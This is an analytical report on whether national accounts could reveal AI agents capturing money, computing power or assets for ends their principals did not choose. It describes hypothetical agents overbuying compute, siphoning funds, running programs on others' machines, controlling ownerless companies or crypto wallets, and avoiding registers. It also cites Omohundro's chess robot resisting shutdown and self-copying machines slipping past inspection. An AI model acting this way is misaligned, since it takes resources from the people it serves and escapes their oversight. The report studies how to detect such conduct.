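# Could National Accounts Reveal AI Agents Gathering Resources for Themselves?

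## AI agents, resources and the national accounts

National accounts are a country's official record of what it produces, who earns income from that production, how people and companies spend or save that income, and what they own and owe. Statisticians keep the record in double-entry form, like a company's books, so every payment appears once for the payer and once for the receiver. The common rulebook is the System of National Accounts, which the United Nations, in *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*, describes as an internationally agreed set of recommendations for measuring economic activity. The current edition is SNA 2025. The UN Economic and Social Council passed its resolution on this edition, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote on June 10, 2025. In the United States, two agencies do most of the work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the figures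 on production and income, and the Federal Reserve Board compiles the financial accounts, which cover assets and debts.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Some of those steps cost money. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) quote an instruction that the technologist Mustafa Suleyman proposed for such a system, which was to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do this, an agent would have to buy stock, pay for services and make deals, and it could in principle spend some of the money on things nobody asked for. This report examines whether the national accounts could reveal AI agents that gather money, computing power or other assets for ends of their own.

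No statistical office is known to have used its accounts this way. BEA's *Chapter 1* (2022), the introduction to the bureau's handbook, lists the principal uses of the US production and income figures, including economic forecasting, monetary policy, budget and tax projections, comparisons between countries, and business planning. It does not list looking for assets controlled by software. This is fairly weak evidence, since the list covers one agency's main uses and dates from December 2022, when AI agents could do very little. An office elsewhere may be trying something similar without having announced it.

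### Why an agent might seek resources

The worry starts from the idea of an instrumental goal, which is something sought because it helps with many other goals, as money does for people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early general statement of this idea for AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The paper predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a number of "drives", including one to acquire resources, and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which help with chess as they do with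 almost any goal, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who loses out.

A later text, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists ways to get resources that already belong to others, from trade through manipulation and theft to murder. Theft is much harder to measure than trade because it produces no invoice and may go unnoticed until somebody checks the balance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term now in general use, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Filing a tax return, for example, helps people with most of their goals, but they have no drive to do it. Even a very modest goal can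 lead an agent to keep using more resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, so long as the resources were free and it had no better use for them.

Bostrom also describes conditions that weaken the argument. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one that competes with others of similar power. Both conditions seem to fit present-day AI agents reasonably well, since computing power is expensive and many other buyers want it.

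Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, makes the most careful objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that the thesis joins two claims, that resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. The first does not imply the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

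Gallow then asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent while knowing nothing of its desires. He treats the desires as a random draw from all possible ones and scores each option A by its expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_W D(W) \cdot P_A(W)$$

Here W is a way the world might turn out, D(W) is how well that outcome satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. Before the draw, no outcome has a better chance of pleasing the agent than any other, and high and low values of D are equally likely. The difference between the scores of any two options is then as likely to be positive as negative. So in a one-off choice between taking over a data center and leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds no bias toward resources as such, but in more complicated choices he finds biases toward options that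 leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward options that open up more choices later.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over outcomes that it can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals will choose the option with the wider range if that range contains the other option's range with room to spare on every side. Money, energy and computing power widen the range if they help with any goal whatever, which Tarsney admits is a considerable idealization. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. His result is most predictive for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, and relatively little can be predicted from it about agents with many rivals, for whom grabbing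 power is risky and requires sacrifices.

David Thorstad's objection is simpler and in some ways harder to answer. Agents usually have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Degree matters too, since most people pursue some money but very few pursue great power at heavy cost to others.

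These objections considerably weaken the claim that advanced AI will by default gather resources without limit. They do less against the smaller claim that some agents will sometimes take more than anyone meant them to have. Companies train agents for jobs rather than choosing their goals at random, and many jobs go better with more computing time. The billionaire example also does not carry over neatly to an agent with access to a corporate purchasing account, which can get more computing power by placing an order that the company pays for. Gallow warns against simply assuming that the costs to such an agent are low, since a cost is whatever the agent does not want. That seems fair. The theory gives a reason to look for agents that acquire resources for themselves, but no estimate of how many there are. Gallow thinks that only careful empirical work on the desires of actual systems will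 settle the matter. Economic statistics would be much more indirect evidence, since they would cover what agents hold and spend.

### What counts as resource capture

From here on, resource capture means that an AI agent gains control of money, computing power or other assets and uses them for ends its principals did not choose. The principals are the people or organizations the agent acts for. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that spends a large budget as instructed has not captured resources.

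This sets capture apart from AI that earns profits for its human owners. If Suleyman's agent makes its million dollars and hands it over, the owners chose that goal and have the money. Such AI may make wealth very unequal, which is a serious but different problem. Capture also differs from people using AI to enrich themselves. A fraudster who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is the agent's principal, so the agent is doing what its principal wants and the stolen money goes to a human.

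An agent's ends can differ from its principals' because no developer can write down in full what an agent should aim for. Hadfield and Koh compare this to a problem economists know from contracts, which cannot cover every contingency. Developers also build agents by machine learning, which leaves the resulting goals opaque, so they cannot be sure what a finished agent is optimizing.

Most of the possibilities fall into four cases. In the first, an agent that makes purchases for a company uses the company's money to order more computing power than its task needs. The agent is authorized to buy, and the supplier gets paid. The agent may simply have misjudged how much it needed, and if the extra machines sit idle, the order was waste. It becomes capture if the agent uses them to run something the company did not ask for. An outsider may find it very hard to tell waste from capture.

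The second case is unlawful taking, in which an agent, without permission, moves money out of an account or runs its own programs on someone else's computers.

The third is holding assets through a company. Suppose a founder registers a firm and puts an agent in charge, and no human takes an active part after that. The agent sells services online, pays for its servers out of the receipts and keeps the surplus in the firm's bank account. If the agent is still carrying out the founder's instructions, the founder chose the ends and this is an ordinary, if neglected, business. If the agent has drifted to other ends, this is capture, and it could continue for years without a single unlawful payment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions in passing that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves".

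In the fourth case, economy-wide absorption, no single agent breaks a rule, but a growing part of all output goes to maintaining and expanding AI. The term "absorption" comes from the economist Anton Korinek, who, according to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes both humans and AI agents as entities that absorb scarce resources and contribute to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), so people's wants still steer most of what the economy makes. They describe how competition could push firms to hand more and more work and decisions to AI, until almost all economic activity might serve AI operations while GDP still looks healthy. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. In the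 model, when buyers cannot perfectly tell sound machines from ones that multiply too fast, the fast-multiplying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero.

The fourth case fits the definition of capture only loosely, because some principal may have approved every purchase even though nobody chose the total. It belongs with the others because it is the case economy-wide statistics seem best suited to show.

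### A very small economy

A made-up island shows how the accounts fit together. It has two companies, no government and no foreign trade. A bakery grows its own wheat and sells $80 of bread a year to the islanders. A workshop builds computers and sells $20 of them a year to the bakery, which uses them to plan its baking. The islanders do all the work and own all the shares in both companies.

| | Bakery | Workshop | Island |
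|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Wages | $45 | $15 | $60 |
| Profit | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Profit paid out to shareholders | $25 | $5 | $30 |
| Profit kept in the company | $10 | $0 | $10 |

The island's output, its GDP, is $100: the market value of everything it produces for final use. The computers count because the bakery keeps them for years. The wheat does not count separately, because its value is already in the bread. Spending is also $100, made up of $80 by households on bread and $20 by the bakery on computers, and the second kind of spending is investment. Income is $100 too, since every dollar of sales ends up as somebody's wages or some company's profit. Labor gets $60 and capital gets $40. (The 60 percent is close to real life: Kulveit and colleagues put the share of US GDP that pays for labor at around 60 percent for over a century.)

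On the island, output, income and spending match exactly. In practice, statisticians estimate total spending and total income from different sources, and the two differ slightly. The BEA publishes the difference as a separate line called the statistical discrepancy.

Households receive $60 in wages and $30 in profits, spend $80 on bread and save the remaining $10. The bakery keeps $10 of its profit, so total saving is $20, the same as investment. The two must be equal in an economy this simple, because saving is the income that people do not spend on consumption and investment is the output that they do not consume. The bakery pays for its computers with its own $10 and the $10 it borrows from households.

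Income and saving are flows, measured as amounts per year. Wealth is a stock, measured at a moment. Macmillan's *Measuring the Value of Economic Activity*, a textbook chapter, compares a flow to the water running from a faucet and a stock to the water in the tub. If the computers have not worn out by the end of the year, the island is $20 richer, in the form of computers. Every asset has an owner, and every debt is also an asset in somebody else's books. The bakery owns the computers and records a $10 debt to the households, who count it as an asset. The households' shares in the bakery are also worth $10 more because of the profit it kept. In total, the households are $20 richer, which is the value of the computers.

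Some consequences for the four cases follow from this arithmetic alone, not from any published study. Suppose an AI agent does the bakery's buying and spends $20 on computers when $12 would have been enough. The accounts still record $20 of workshop sales, $20 of investment and $20 of computers owned by the bakery, just as they would if the shareholders had wanted all of them. If the agent instead siphons off $3 of the bakery's cash, the accounts have to record that $3 under somebody's name. Economy-wide absorption would change the proportions. With $50 of bread and $50 of computers, output would still be $100, and the table would show that the islanders were eating less, but not whether they had chosen to.

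If the shareholders then lose interest and leave the agent to run the bakery alone, the computers still belong to the bakery and the shares to the islanders. In the accounts, an owner must be a unit that can own assets, owe debts and make transactions in its own right. On this island, only the households and the two companies qualify, so the agent has no entry in the accounts even though it decides what happens to the computers.

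## Who counts as an owner in the accounts

The agent running the island's bakery had no entry in the accounts because it could not own assets, owe debts or make transactions in its own right. National accountants call an economic entity that can do these things an institutional unit. The definition comes from the UN Statistics Division's *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a draft chapter of SNA 2025.

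The definition is unlikely to change in the final text. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* covers 50 comments from 18 respondents on the draft and proposes no change to the definition. In February 2026 the UN Statistics Division's *National Accounts* page still offered a pre-edit version of the standard. The recommended time for countries to adopt it is 2029–2030 (IMF 2025). Until then, most will probably keep using the 2008 edition, which has the same definition.

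### Testing an agent against the definition

The draft chapter lists four main attributes of an institutional unit. One is that the unit is entitled to own goods or assets, and can therefore exchange them with other units. An AI agent lacks this attribute, even if it holds the password to a bank account and is the only party able to use that account. The attribute requires a right to own, and no court would order a bank to return money to a piece of software.

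A unit also makes economic decisions for which it is itself legally accountable. Agents make economic decisions, such as which supplier to use and how much to pay, but nobody can sue or fine an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong advice about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay.

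The same problem comes up with debts. A unit can typically enter into contracts and take on liabilities on its own behalf. An agent can accept a supplier's terms, but the person or company it acts for owes the resulting debt. Without such a person or company, the supplier would have nobody to collect from.

The remaining attribute is a complete set of accounts, including a balance sheet, which must either exist or be possible and economically meaningful to compile. An agent meets this requirement better than the others, since software can log every payment it makes. It is harder to decide where one agent ends and another begins. If a company runs ten copies of an agent that all draw on one pot of money, a separate balance sheet for each copy would mean very little. Statisticians already face this problem with families, whose members own things jointly, pool their income and decide together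 what to buy, so they treat the household as the unit rather than each person in it. They could also treat the ten copies as one unit, so this problem doesn't seem to rule agents out.

The failures are legal, so a more capable agent would fail in the same way, but a change in its legal standing would help.

According to the UN Statistics Division, two kinds of real-world entity can qualify as units. The first is human beings, alone or grouped in households. The second is legal or social entities, such as corporations, non-profit institutions and government bodies, which law or society recognizes as existing independently of the people who own or control them.

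The accounts count households as owners, and people who live for long periods in prisons or convents form "institutional households" even if they have almost no say in economic matters. Membership depends on being a natural person and has little to do with autonomy, so an agent that runs an entire business is still not a member.

The argument that an agent could be a legal or social entity looks weak at present. If people came to deal with particular agents as parties in their own right, a statistician might cite the words "or society" to argue that society had recognized them. But the agents would still not be legally accountable or have a right to the assets they held.

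The new standard counts AI among the things that units own. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions* puts AI systems under computer software, a category of asset that covers programs expected to be used in production for more than one year. An agent in the bakery's office would therefore be an asset, as the oven is.

### Legal owners and economic owners

The accounts distinguish legal from economic ownership. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, another draft chapter, defines the legal owner as the unit legally entitled to claim the benefits of an asset. The economic owner is the unit entitled to the benefits of using the asset in an economic activity because it has accepted the risks. The two are often the same unit. Where they differ, "owner" in the accounts means the economic owner.

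The legal owner of a leased asset can be different from its economic owner. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), which reproduces the draft chapter on contracts and leases, names three kinds of lease (operating, finance and resource) and treats the difference between legal and economic ownership as fundamental to telling them apart. Resource leases are for natural resources such as land, and the bakery's computers can illustrate the other two.

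Suppose a new bank on the island buys $20 of computers from the workshop and leases them to the bakery for their whole working life. The bakery must keep paying even if the computers turn out to be useless. In this arrangement, called a finance lease, the bank has the legal title, but the bakery is the economic owner because it has the risks and benefits. If the bakery instead rents the computers by the month and can return them at any time, the arrangement is an operating lease. The bank is then both the legal and the economic owner, because it bears the risk of being stuck with old machines.

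| | Legal owner | Bakery's balance sheet | Bank's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Bank | Computers worth $20, debt of $20 | Loan to bakery of $20 |
| Operating lease | Bank | Nothing | Computers worth $20 |

Statisticians treat the finance lease as a loan. If the bakery pays the bank $6 in the first year, they might record $5 as repayment and $1 as interest, with no rent. Under the operating lease, they record the whole $6 as payment for a service.

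National accountants are willing to treat a party without legal title as the owner of an asset. To count as the owner, an AI agent would have to have accepted the asset's risks and gained a right to its benefits in return. The clearest test case is an asset that only an agent can use.

### A wallet that only an agent can open

Cryptocurrency makes such an asset possible. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without asking a bank. Suppose a woman gives an agent $1,000 of cryptocurrency to trade with. The agent moves the coins to a new wallet, keeps the only key, and trades until the wallet holds $5,000.

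The agent has complete control of the coins, but it has no right to them. The woman supplied the money and it is her loss if the coins disappear, so she is probably both the legal and the economic owner. Her position is like that of someone whose savings are in a safe she can't open. In the accounts, her household is $5,000 wealthy, including money that she may never be able to spend. (This is an inference from the general definitions, not official guidance, as are the answers for the other cases below.)

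Identifying an owner is harder if no person has a traceable claim to the agent's wallet. Someone might have released the agent anonymously, for example, and it might have earned its coins by selling services to strangers. The UN Statistics Division states that macroeconomic statistics recognize no item without a legal owner who can claim its benefits, individually or collectively. Read literally, this excludes the wallet from the accounts, even though the agent could use it to rent a thousand servers. A court might eventually decide that the coins belong to whoever released the agent, or to the state. The wallet should then have an owner, but a statistician would have no easy way to find out who it was. When a wallet has an owner, its coins count as non-financial assets, provided they are not a claim on their issuer.

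### Whose balance sheet?

Overbuying with an employer's money is the simplest of the four cases. When a commercial agent buys something on another party's orders and at that party's expense, the UN Statistics Division attributes the purchase directly to that party. The agent's accounts show only its fee. This rule is about human brokers and firms, but it fits software well, except that an AI agent has no accounts in which to record a fee.

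So all the computers that the bakery's agent bought, including the $8 worth it did not need, go on the bakery's balance sheet. The bakery is their economic owner because it paid for them, has the right to them, and loses money if they are worthless. This remains true even though an agent that overbuys is arguably no longer acting on orders, and even if the agent uses the extra $8 of machines for a project of its own.

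If the agent rents the extra computing power from a cloud company, the accounts may show even less. The arrangement resembles an operating lease, so the machines stay on the cloud company's balance sheet and the bakery gains no asset. The bakery's costs rise by $8 and its profit falls by $8, as with any other bill.

Theft is more awkward, because statisticians do not treat it as a transaction. A transaction between two units requires mutual agreement. The accounts include illegal drug sales because buyer and seller both agree to them, but statisticians record no estimate under household spending for goods stolen from homes. If thefts redistribute a significant amount of wealth, statisticians record them as "other flows", a category that also covers losses from earthquakes.

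If the $3 that the agent siphoned from the bakery is large enough to matter on the island, statisticians record a $3 fall in the bakery's assets under other flows. If the money goes to a bank account in a person's name, it counts as an asset of that person's household. If the agent converts it into cryptocurrency and keeps the only key, there is no good way to decide who owns it. A statistician could leave the asset with the bakery, which still has a legal claim to it, assign it to whoever runs the agent, or omit it from the accounts.

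Theft is also a partial exception to the idea that accountants care only about rights. The UN Statistics Division describes an "other flow" in which one institutional unit "effectively" removes an asset from its owner without the owner's agreement. The victim may well keep a legal claim, but the accounts change because the asset is in fact gone. The taker in this description is itself an institutional unit; otherwise, the case would be a promising precedent for recording what AI agents control.

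When an agent runs its programs on someone else's computers without permission, no asset changes owner. The victim pays a higher electricity bill, which looks like an ordinary cost in the accounts.

An agent that holds assets through a company avoids these difficulties, because the company is an institutional unit. The company can own servers, sign contracts, borrow and be sued. Its servers and cash appear on its own balance sheet, among the assets of corporations. The founder's household owns the shares, so in the accounts a human still owns everything indirectly. If the company has no office or staff, it counts as resident where it was incorporated, under the UN Statistics Division's rule for special-purpose companies with few other ties to a location.

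Such a company could gather assets for a long time without looking strange. The three basic economic activities in the accounts are production, consumption to satisfy human wants, and accumulation. Households consume, while corporations other than the central bank produce, accumulate or do both, and by definition do no final consumption. A household that earned a million dollars a year and never bought food would look like a mistake in the data, but a company that earned a million dollars, spent it on servers and paid no dividend would look like many other young technology companies.

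The agent's hoard differs from an ordinary firm's retained profit in whether people chose it and whether they will ever benefit from it, but a balance sheet doesn't show either of these things.

Economy-wide absorption does not depend on who the owner is, since every machine in that case can have a perfectly normal corporate owner.

### Companies without human members

The founder is the last human in the company case, and some legal scholars have asked whether the law requires even one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, raised the possibility in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American type of business whose owners are called "members". In Bayern's scheme, a person sets up an LLC and adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to act as a piece of software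 determines. The person then withdraws. This leaves a company with no members, which can still own property and make contracts, with software making its decisions.

One obstacle is that the model LLC statute, adopted by several US states, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override.

Other scholars disagree about whether this works and how much it matters. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubts that courts would accept it. Lynn LoPucki takes the possibility seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and finds it alarming, since companies controlled by algorithms could be very useful to criminals. LoPucki also doubts that governments would stop such companies, because jurisdictions compete to attract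 company registrations. No court appears to have settled the question.

The company is an institutional unit in the national accounts, with the servers on its balance sheet, whether Bayern or Scherer is right. If Bayern is right, it has no shareholders. If Scherer is right, the agent needs a human member on paper, perhaps one who has forgotten about the company, and that member's household has an ownership stake to record.

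National accounts already include units whose profits no outsider can claim. Non-profit institutions can run surpluses, but the organizations that set them up, control them or finance them have no right to that money. A company with no shareholders would be similar in this respect, though it would have a different purpose.

Making the agent itself a legal person would change much more. No country appears to have done so. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly so that the robots could be responsible for damage they caused. In 2020 the Parliament instead stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Some US states have ruled it out by statute. A 2022 Idaho law bars AI from receiving personhood, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize it.

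There are good reasons for such laws, one being that a company should not be able to blame its software for harm, but they have a side effect on statistics. If an agent could own property and answer for its debts, it would have all four attributes of an institutional unit, and its holdings would belong in the accounts under its own name. Without personhood, its holdings have to be recorded under someone else's name. A ban on AI personhood also seems unlikely to stop a company with a human member from following an agent's decisions, since the company is the legal person in that arrangement.

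### Entitlement and control

The main conceptual objection to using national accounts to detect resource capture is that they record who is entitled to resources, whereas capture depends on who controls them. The UN Statistics Division describes the system's purpose as measuring economic value and identifying who has claims on it. An AI agent can have full practical control of a server, a bank account or a company without having a claim on any of them. When it takes control, nobody's claims change, so even accounts compiled correctly from better data need not change.

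Statisticians do sometimes consider who controls a corporation. The UN Statistics Division defines control as the ability to determine the corporation's general policy, including its key financial and operating decisions. An agent in charge of a company does exactly that. In practice, however, the test is whether an investor has more than 50 percent of the voting power, so the founder who stopped paying attention years ago but still has all the votes counts as in control, and the agent does not.

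The best reply to the objection is that the accounts are already full of useful fictions, and statisticians could add another. For example, the accounting rules require all land and buildings in a country to have resident owners. When a German couple buy a house in Portugal, statisticians therefore invent a Portuguese owner, called a "notional resident unit", which exists in the accounts but not in Portuguese law. The unit owns the house, and the couple own a financial claim on the unit.

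Statisticians also record payments that never took place. When a foreign-owned company keeps its profits, they record the profits as if the company had paid them to its foreign owners and the owners had then put the money back in. They do this because keeping the profits was in effect the owners' decision to invest. If statisticians can record such payments, it seems they could in principle also record an owner that the law does not recognize.

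The precedent is weaker than it looks because the German couple have a real right to the house. The notional unit changes the country where the house's owner is recorded, but the couple still receive the benefits. The invented dividend also goes to people who own the company. A notional unit for an AI agent would instead have to assign assets to something with no right to them, taking them off the books of a person or company that does have a right. The bakery's shareholders, for example, could reasonably object if statisticians removed its computers from its accounts.

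A closer precedent may be the quasi-corporation, a business that a household or government owns directly, without having set up a company, but that behaves much like a company and has a complete set of accounts. The UN Statistics Division treats it as a separate institutional unit, giving more weight to how the business operates than to its legal form. If a household's business begins to behave this way, statisticians reclassify it, moving the business and its assets from the household sector to the corporate sector.

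A similar rule could cover a pool of assets that an agent manages on its own, with separate records and no human taking part. The pool would become its own unit, and its legal owners would hold a claim on it, as the couple do on their notional unit. This would respect everyone's rights and still record the agent's holdings in one place. The rule would be new, but it does not seem to contradict anything basic in the system.

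Statisticians would still need to know where to apply such a rule. Portugal's property records can show which houses have foreign owners. No comparable register lists the accounts, wallets and companies that agents run without human involvement, and an agent pursuing its own goals might have reason to avoid being listed. Statisticians could therefore use a notional unit to record a capture that somebody had already discovered, but they would need other evidence to discover it.

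## The argument that capture would show in the totals

The national accounts could not list an AI agent by name, but capture might still show in the totals. If agents took a growing share of what an economy produces, total consumption could show it even if no single balance sheet looked odd, as it did when the island went from $80 of bread to $50.

The model of absorption in Anton Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) comes closest to this idea. Korinek imagines an observer from another galaxy who sees people and machines interacting and can't tell whether the people control the machines or the little black boxes in their hands control the people.

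### Two kinds of entity

Economists normally treat humans as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats them alike, as entities that supply something to production and absorb output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. In symbols:

$$X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)$$

L^h and L^m are the work that humans and machines supply, and A^h and A^m are the productivity of each kind of work. T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The function F gives total output Y, all of which goes either to humans (X^h) or to machines (X^m). Each population grows if its members absorb more than they need for upkeep and shrinks if they absorb less.

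The two populations are rivals because the factor T is fixed. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, describes related work with Joseph Stiglitz on machines that can fully replace workers. If everything else in the economy is reproducible, machines accumulate without limit and workers are not necessarily worse off. If production also needs land, landowners eventually get all the gains and workers lose.

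Korinek's "absorption frontier" is the set of combinations of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain indefinitely. If machines are not very productive, each extra machine uses more than it adds, so the economy can support fewer people. If they are productive enough, the first machines let the economy support more people, but beyond a certain number, adding machines again reduces how many people it can support.

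Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out where the change happens in a simple case:

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is the share of output that pays for the fixed factor. If s^h and s^m are the upkeep of one human and one machine, machines make room for more people only if

$$(1-\alpha)\frac{A^m}{s^m} > \frac{A^h}{s^h}$$

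For example, if land earns a third of output, a machine has to do more than one and a half times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person does. It has to do more than a person because each additional worker, human or machine, has less land to work with.

An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls resources, and Korinek describes two ways machines could gain control. The first is within the system of property rights, where machines might start with an endowment or accumulate wealth faster than people because they are more productive or more patient. The second is outside that system, through superior cunning or force, and his example is the computer virus. Holding assets through a company is an example of the first, and taking them unlawfully is an example of the second. Overbuying falls somewhere between the two, because the purchase is valid but the buyer is abusing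 its position.

In the model, machines could produce solely for other machines, so Korinek calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand. If machine productivity keeps growing, the human population in the model shrinks toward zero unless machines never gain any property rights, have no use for the fixed resources that people's consumption requires, or need some good that can't be made without human labor.

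### What Korinek expected to see

In 2018 Korinek listed several developments in the US economy that were consistent with the rise of artificial agents:

- Labor's share of income was falling.
- Inputs that AI needs, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, were getting more expensive.
- The overall basket of things machines absorb was getting cheaper relative to the basket humans absorb.
- High-tech companies were accumulating more and more resources, including savings that they did not pay out.

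The second and third items can both be true, because a few scarce inputs can rise in price while chips and storage get much cheaper. A dollar spent on the machine side then produces more growth than a dollar spent on the human side. Darden School of Business reports Korinek's estimate that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human economy had barely grown.

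Korinek also tried to read absorption directly from the US accounts. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, relabels the figures for the second quarter of 2018. Consumption, at 68 percent of GDP, becomes human absorption. Investment, at 18 percent, becomes machine absorption, and government spending, at 17 percent, is shared. (The figures add up to more than 100 because the country imported more than it exported.)

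This division is rough. Investment includes new houses, which people live in, and this makes the machine figure too high. Korinek thinks the figure is also far too low in another respect, because companies treat most of what AI uses as a running cost. A company's electricity and rented computing power count as intermediate spending, so they never appear in GDP as a separate final use.

A bigger difficulty is that the signs were already present in 2018, when no AI system could run a business or manage a budget. Korinek wrote that the emergence of artificial agents "may already be happening", but he used the term broadly. He counted high-tech corporations as possible early examples, and the agents he described need not be conscious or have goals that differ from their owners'. For capture in the narrower sense, the 2018 signs look like a false alarm, because all four can appear when people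 are simply buying a lot of technology.

### Machines that copy themselves

Korinek's model doesn't explain how machines would get ahead in an economy where humans do the buying. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives one mechanism, using a model in which machines can make copies of themselves or goods for people. The software in a machine of type h first makes h copies of the machine, then uses the remaining capacity to make goods. The best type for people is h = 1, which only replaces itself. People decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug any they don't want.

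If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of excessive copiers can fall to zero. Firms then have little reason to power them, so they fail to spread. If buyers can't read the software at all, they give every machine the same electricity, and the excessive copiers multiply fastest.

The surprising result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. Suppose they observe the number of copies with an error of at most a in either direction, and destroy all the copies made by any machine whose reading is too high to be normal. A type-h machine then multiplies each generation by at least

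$$h \cdot G(1 + a - h)$$

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Take a machine that makes 1.01 copies and an error of up to 0.1, with errors becoming steadily rarer toward that limit. Inspectors catch one such machine in 200, so its line grows by a factor of about 1.01 × 0.995, or half a percent per generation. After a thousand generations there would be more than a hundred times as many, if prices had not changed by then. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation gets through like this however precise the inspection is. That is why human consumption ends up at zero in the model's only stable outcome.

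The proof depends on large errors being very rare. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, inspectors would catch the same machine one time in 20, and its guaranteed growth factor would be 0.96, so the proof would fail. Unlike real firms, those in the model also cannot edit the software. The result is better read as a warning about small, hard-to-see biases than as a forecast.

This model also complicates the idea that capture would look like an investment boom. In its final state, machines and electricity both have a price of zero. National accounts value output at market prices, so they would record zero output even though the economy was full of working machines. In Korinek's model, by contrast, machine absorption would be a large part of measured output.

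### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus used data to study a related question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines the singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. For practical purposes, he puts it at growth of 20 percent a year.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is above one, firms can keep shifting from labor to ever cheaper information capital, which then helps to produce more of itself. If it is below one, labor remains the bottleneck, and better computers eventually add little to growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Capital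 ends up with nearly all the income, but wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, so people can get extremely rich even as labor's share of income collapses.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since revised them and added others, and is updated monthly. The last column shows its ratings as of July 1, 2026.

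| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
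| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results and found that the singularity was about a century or more away. He called this kind of projection "primitive", and extending a steady trend seems a poor way to date an event whose main feature is acceleration.

In July, the Stanford tracker rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found nothing decisive. The strong ratings mean less than they seem to, because the Lab compares recent values with a pre-2020 trend that it holds flat from 2010. An old trend that continues can therefore count as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that began before AI agents existed.

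One of the added indicators is closer to Ely and Szentes. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up paying for capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no human labor at any stage. For electronics, the figure is flat or falling slightly.

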